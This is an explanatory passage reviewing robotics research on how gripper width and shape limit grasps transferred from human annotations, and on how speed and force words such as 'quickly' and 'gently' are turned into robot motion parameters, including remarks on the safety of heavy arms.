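A gripper's width can also rule out a grasp, however hard it squeezes. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) studied this with an existing dataset in which people had marked where a hand could grasp an object or wrap around it. They simulated a robot arm with each of two grippers, which opened to 85 mm and 140 mm. For each gripper, the arm tried every marked point from five directions, and the researchers kept the mark if at least one attempt lifted the object stably.

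They also listed which grasps are possible for 13 household objects, based on the objects' dimensions. Four objects are too wide for the narrow gripper, and one is too wide for the wide gripper. Dividing an object's width by the gripper's opening gives a ratio like those in Warren's experiments, and the grasp is impossible when this ratio is above 1.

| Object | Width to grasp | Ratio for 85 mm gripper | Ratio for 140 mm gripper |
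|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | 68 mm | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Small mug | 81 mm | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Large mug | 93 mm | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Coffee can | 102 mm | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Pitcher | 145 mm | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The dataset's annotators were right that a person can wrap a hand around the large mug without closing it completely, but a gripper with two straight jaws has to fit across the whole mug. The list is probably too strict in treating the large mug as impossible for the narrow gripper to grasp anywhere, since the jaws could presumably close on its handle.

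Yaseen and colleagues then trained networks to predict where each gripper could grasp an object from its 3D shape. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by the total area the two cover. For wrapping around objects, a network trained on the wide gripper scored 63.3% when tested on the narrow one, while a network trained on the narrow gripper scored 26.6% on the wide one.

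The network trained on data from the narrow gripper was almost always right about the regions it marked, but it found only 27% of the places where the wide gripper could wrap around an object, so nearly all its errors were false negatives. A model that assumed a human body by default would make the same kind of error about a very strong robot, but this network made it because it was trained on a gripper that had rarely managed to wrap around an object.

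Giving a network a description of the robot raised the average score by only 1.18 points. The description had 21 numbers, including the arm's reach, the limits of its joints and the gripper's opening. The researchers conclude that predictions must take the robot into account, but the list of mugs and cans is better evidence for this than the small gain in score. They point out that the two robots differed only in how far the gripper opened, and expect a description to help more when robots differ in other ways.

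### Adapting human contact regions to a gripper

A gripper may also fail on objects that fit between its jaws, because it needs different points of contact from a hand. In *ART*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared human and robot contact regions on 2,137 objects, mostly in simulation. Five annotators marked where a person would touch each object to grasp, push, drag or tilt it. The researchers then had a simulated robot attempt the same actions and recorded where it succeeded. The human regions were generally larger than the robot's and overlapped poorly with them, scoring a little over 0.3 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match.

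A hand can spread its contact over a broad area, but a two-jaw gripper usually needs two points on opposite sides of an object. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to convert the regions a human hand would touch into contact points for the gripper. The network uses the object's shape and the action to discard places the gripper can't use and move the contact to suitable ones.

The trials tested the results on a real arm with 12 objects, four actions and 10 tries for each combination. With five methods to compare, this came to 2,400 attempts. The table gives the success rates for three of the methods.

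| Action | Human regions used directly | Network without human regions | Network with human regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 55.0% | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Push | 66.7% | 75.8% | 92.5% |
| Drag | 63.3% | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| Tilt | 48.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| All | 58.3% | 70.8% | 86.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors the networks over the human-marked regions. The robot chose its contact points by ranking them. The networks gave each point a graded score, but the annotators had only marked each point as inside or outside a region, so their marks couldn't show which points inside were best. Some of the 28-point improvement may come from the networks' finer scores rather than from adapting a hand's contacts to a gripper. Testing equally coarse regions marked for the gripper would have shown how much.

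The human regions were still useful once the network had adapted them. Four of the 12 objects, including a computer mouse and a phone stand, were absent from the training data. On these, the network succeeded in 89% of tries with the human regions and 59% without them. On the other eight, the rates were 85% and 77%. The regions a person would touch evidently gave the network a good starting point on unfamiliar objects, even though the robot couldn't simply copy the person.

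Both studies show that data made from a human standpoint can be wrong for a gripper, and that data from the robot can correct it. Neither tested a language model, so they don't show whether one makes the same mistakes when it chooses where a robot should grip. Zhang and colleagues used only one gripper on the real robot, so a network for a different gripper would need its own tests.

### Speed words as multipliers

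People also use words such as "quickly" and "gently" to tell robots how to move. One way to handle these adverbs is to treat them as changes to a skill's current settings. *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs* (2021) took this approach before large language models were common, and treated phrases such as "a little" and "much" as multipliers on those changes.

In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a language model guided by a written prompt converts a person's request into multipliers for the robot's current speed and force. By default, it doubles speed or force when asked to increase it and halves it when asked to decrease it. The model can choose a smaller change for "just a bit faster" or a larger one for "way too rough".

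Doubling the robot's current speed for "faster" and halving it for "slower" avoids having to decide what counts as fast in metres per second, so a human idea of speed is unlikely to influence the result. But the new speed depends entirely on the starting speed. In an invented example, a desktop arm is moving at 0.1 m/s and a large industrial arm at 2 m/s. "Faster" changes these speeds to 0.2 and 4 m/s, and "slower" to 0.05 and 1 m/s. After slowing down as asked, the heavy industrial arm could still badly injure someone at 1 m/s.

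*TempoBridge* (2026) tested speed words on a real robot arm, the xArm6. The arm ran a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In each of three tasks, such as putting a mug on a coaster, the researchers asked for one part "quickly" and the other "slowly", then swapped the two words. TempoBridge converts the words into a factor that scales the movements of the joints and their limits. The median speed of the robot's tool was higher for "quickly" than for "slowly" in all three tasks, without training on examples of fast and slow movement.

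The words changed the robot's speed in the right direction, but this result doesn't show whether the speeds were sensible for that arm. The real-robot trials also didn't vary the arm. A factor that works well for a light arm carrying an apple might be dangerous for a machine with a 100 kg payload, which takes much longer to stop.

### When "gently" needs a number

Some instructions require a specific force. In the DeliGrasp trials, changing the verb from "pick" to "check" lowered the target force on an avocado from 3.9 N to 0.5 N, so that the robot could feel how ripe it was without bruising it. The target for a tomato was 0.2 N. These forces depend mainly on how easily the fruit bruises, so they should be similar for weak and strong grippers whose fingers have the same shape and softness.

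People may also mean different forces by the same words. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025) describes a system trained to translate between phrases such as "gently left" and forces that change over four seconds. It notes that one phrase could correspond to very different forces for different users. A model that learned an average from human examples might therefore be too rough for one person and too gentle for another, even if its information about the robot was correct.

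Robots that touch people should follow a human standard of gentleness. "Gently" then means gently enough for the person, just as whether a pool is "deep for my daughter" depends on the daughter. A powerful robot shouldn't press harder on someone's arm just because its maximum force is higher. In an empty warehouse, a speed word can require a different standard. "Slowly" might depend on how soon the machine can stop or whether its load will tip over.

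A test of how language models handle speed should therefore vary the robot and its surroundings separately. Testers could ask a model how many metres per second "slowly" means for a desktop arm and an industrial arm, each working alone or with a person beside it. The four answers would be much the same if the model applied human speeds everywhere. If it adjusted for the machine and the person, it would slow the industrial arm most when someone was close to it.
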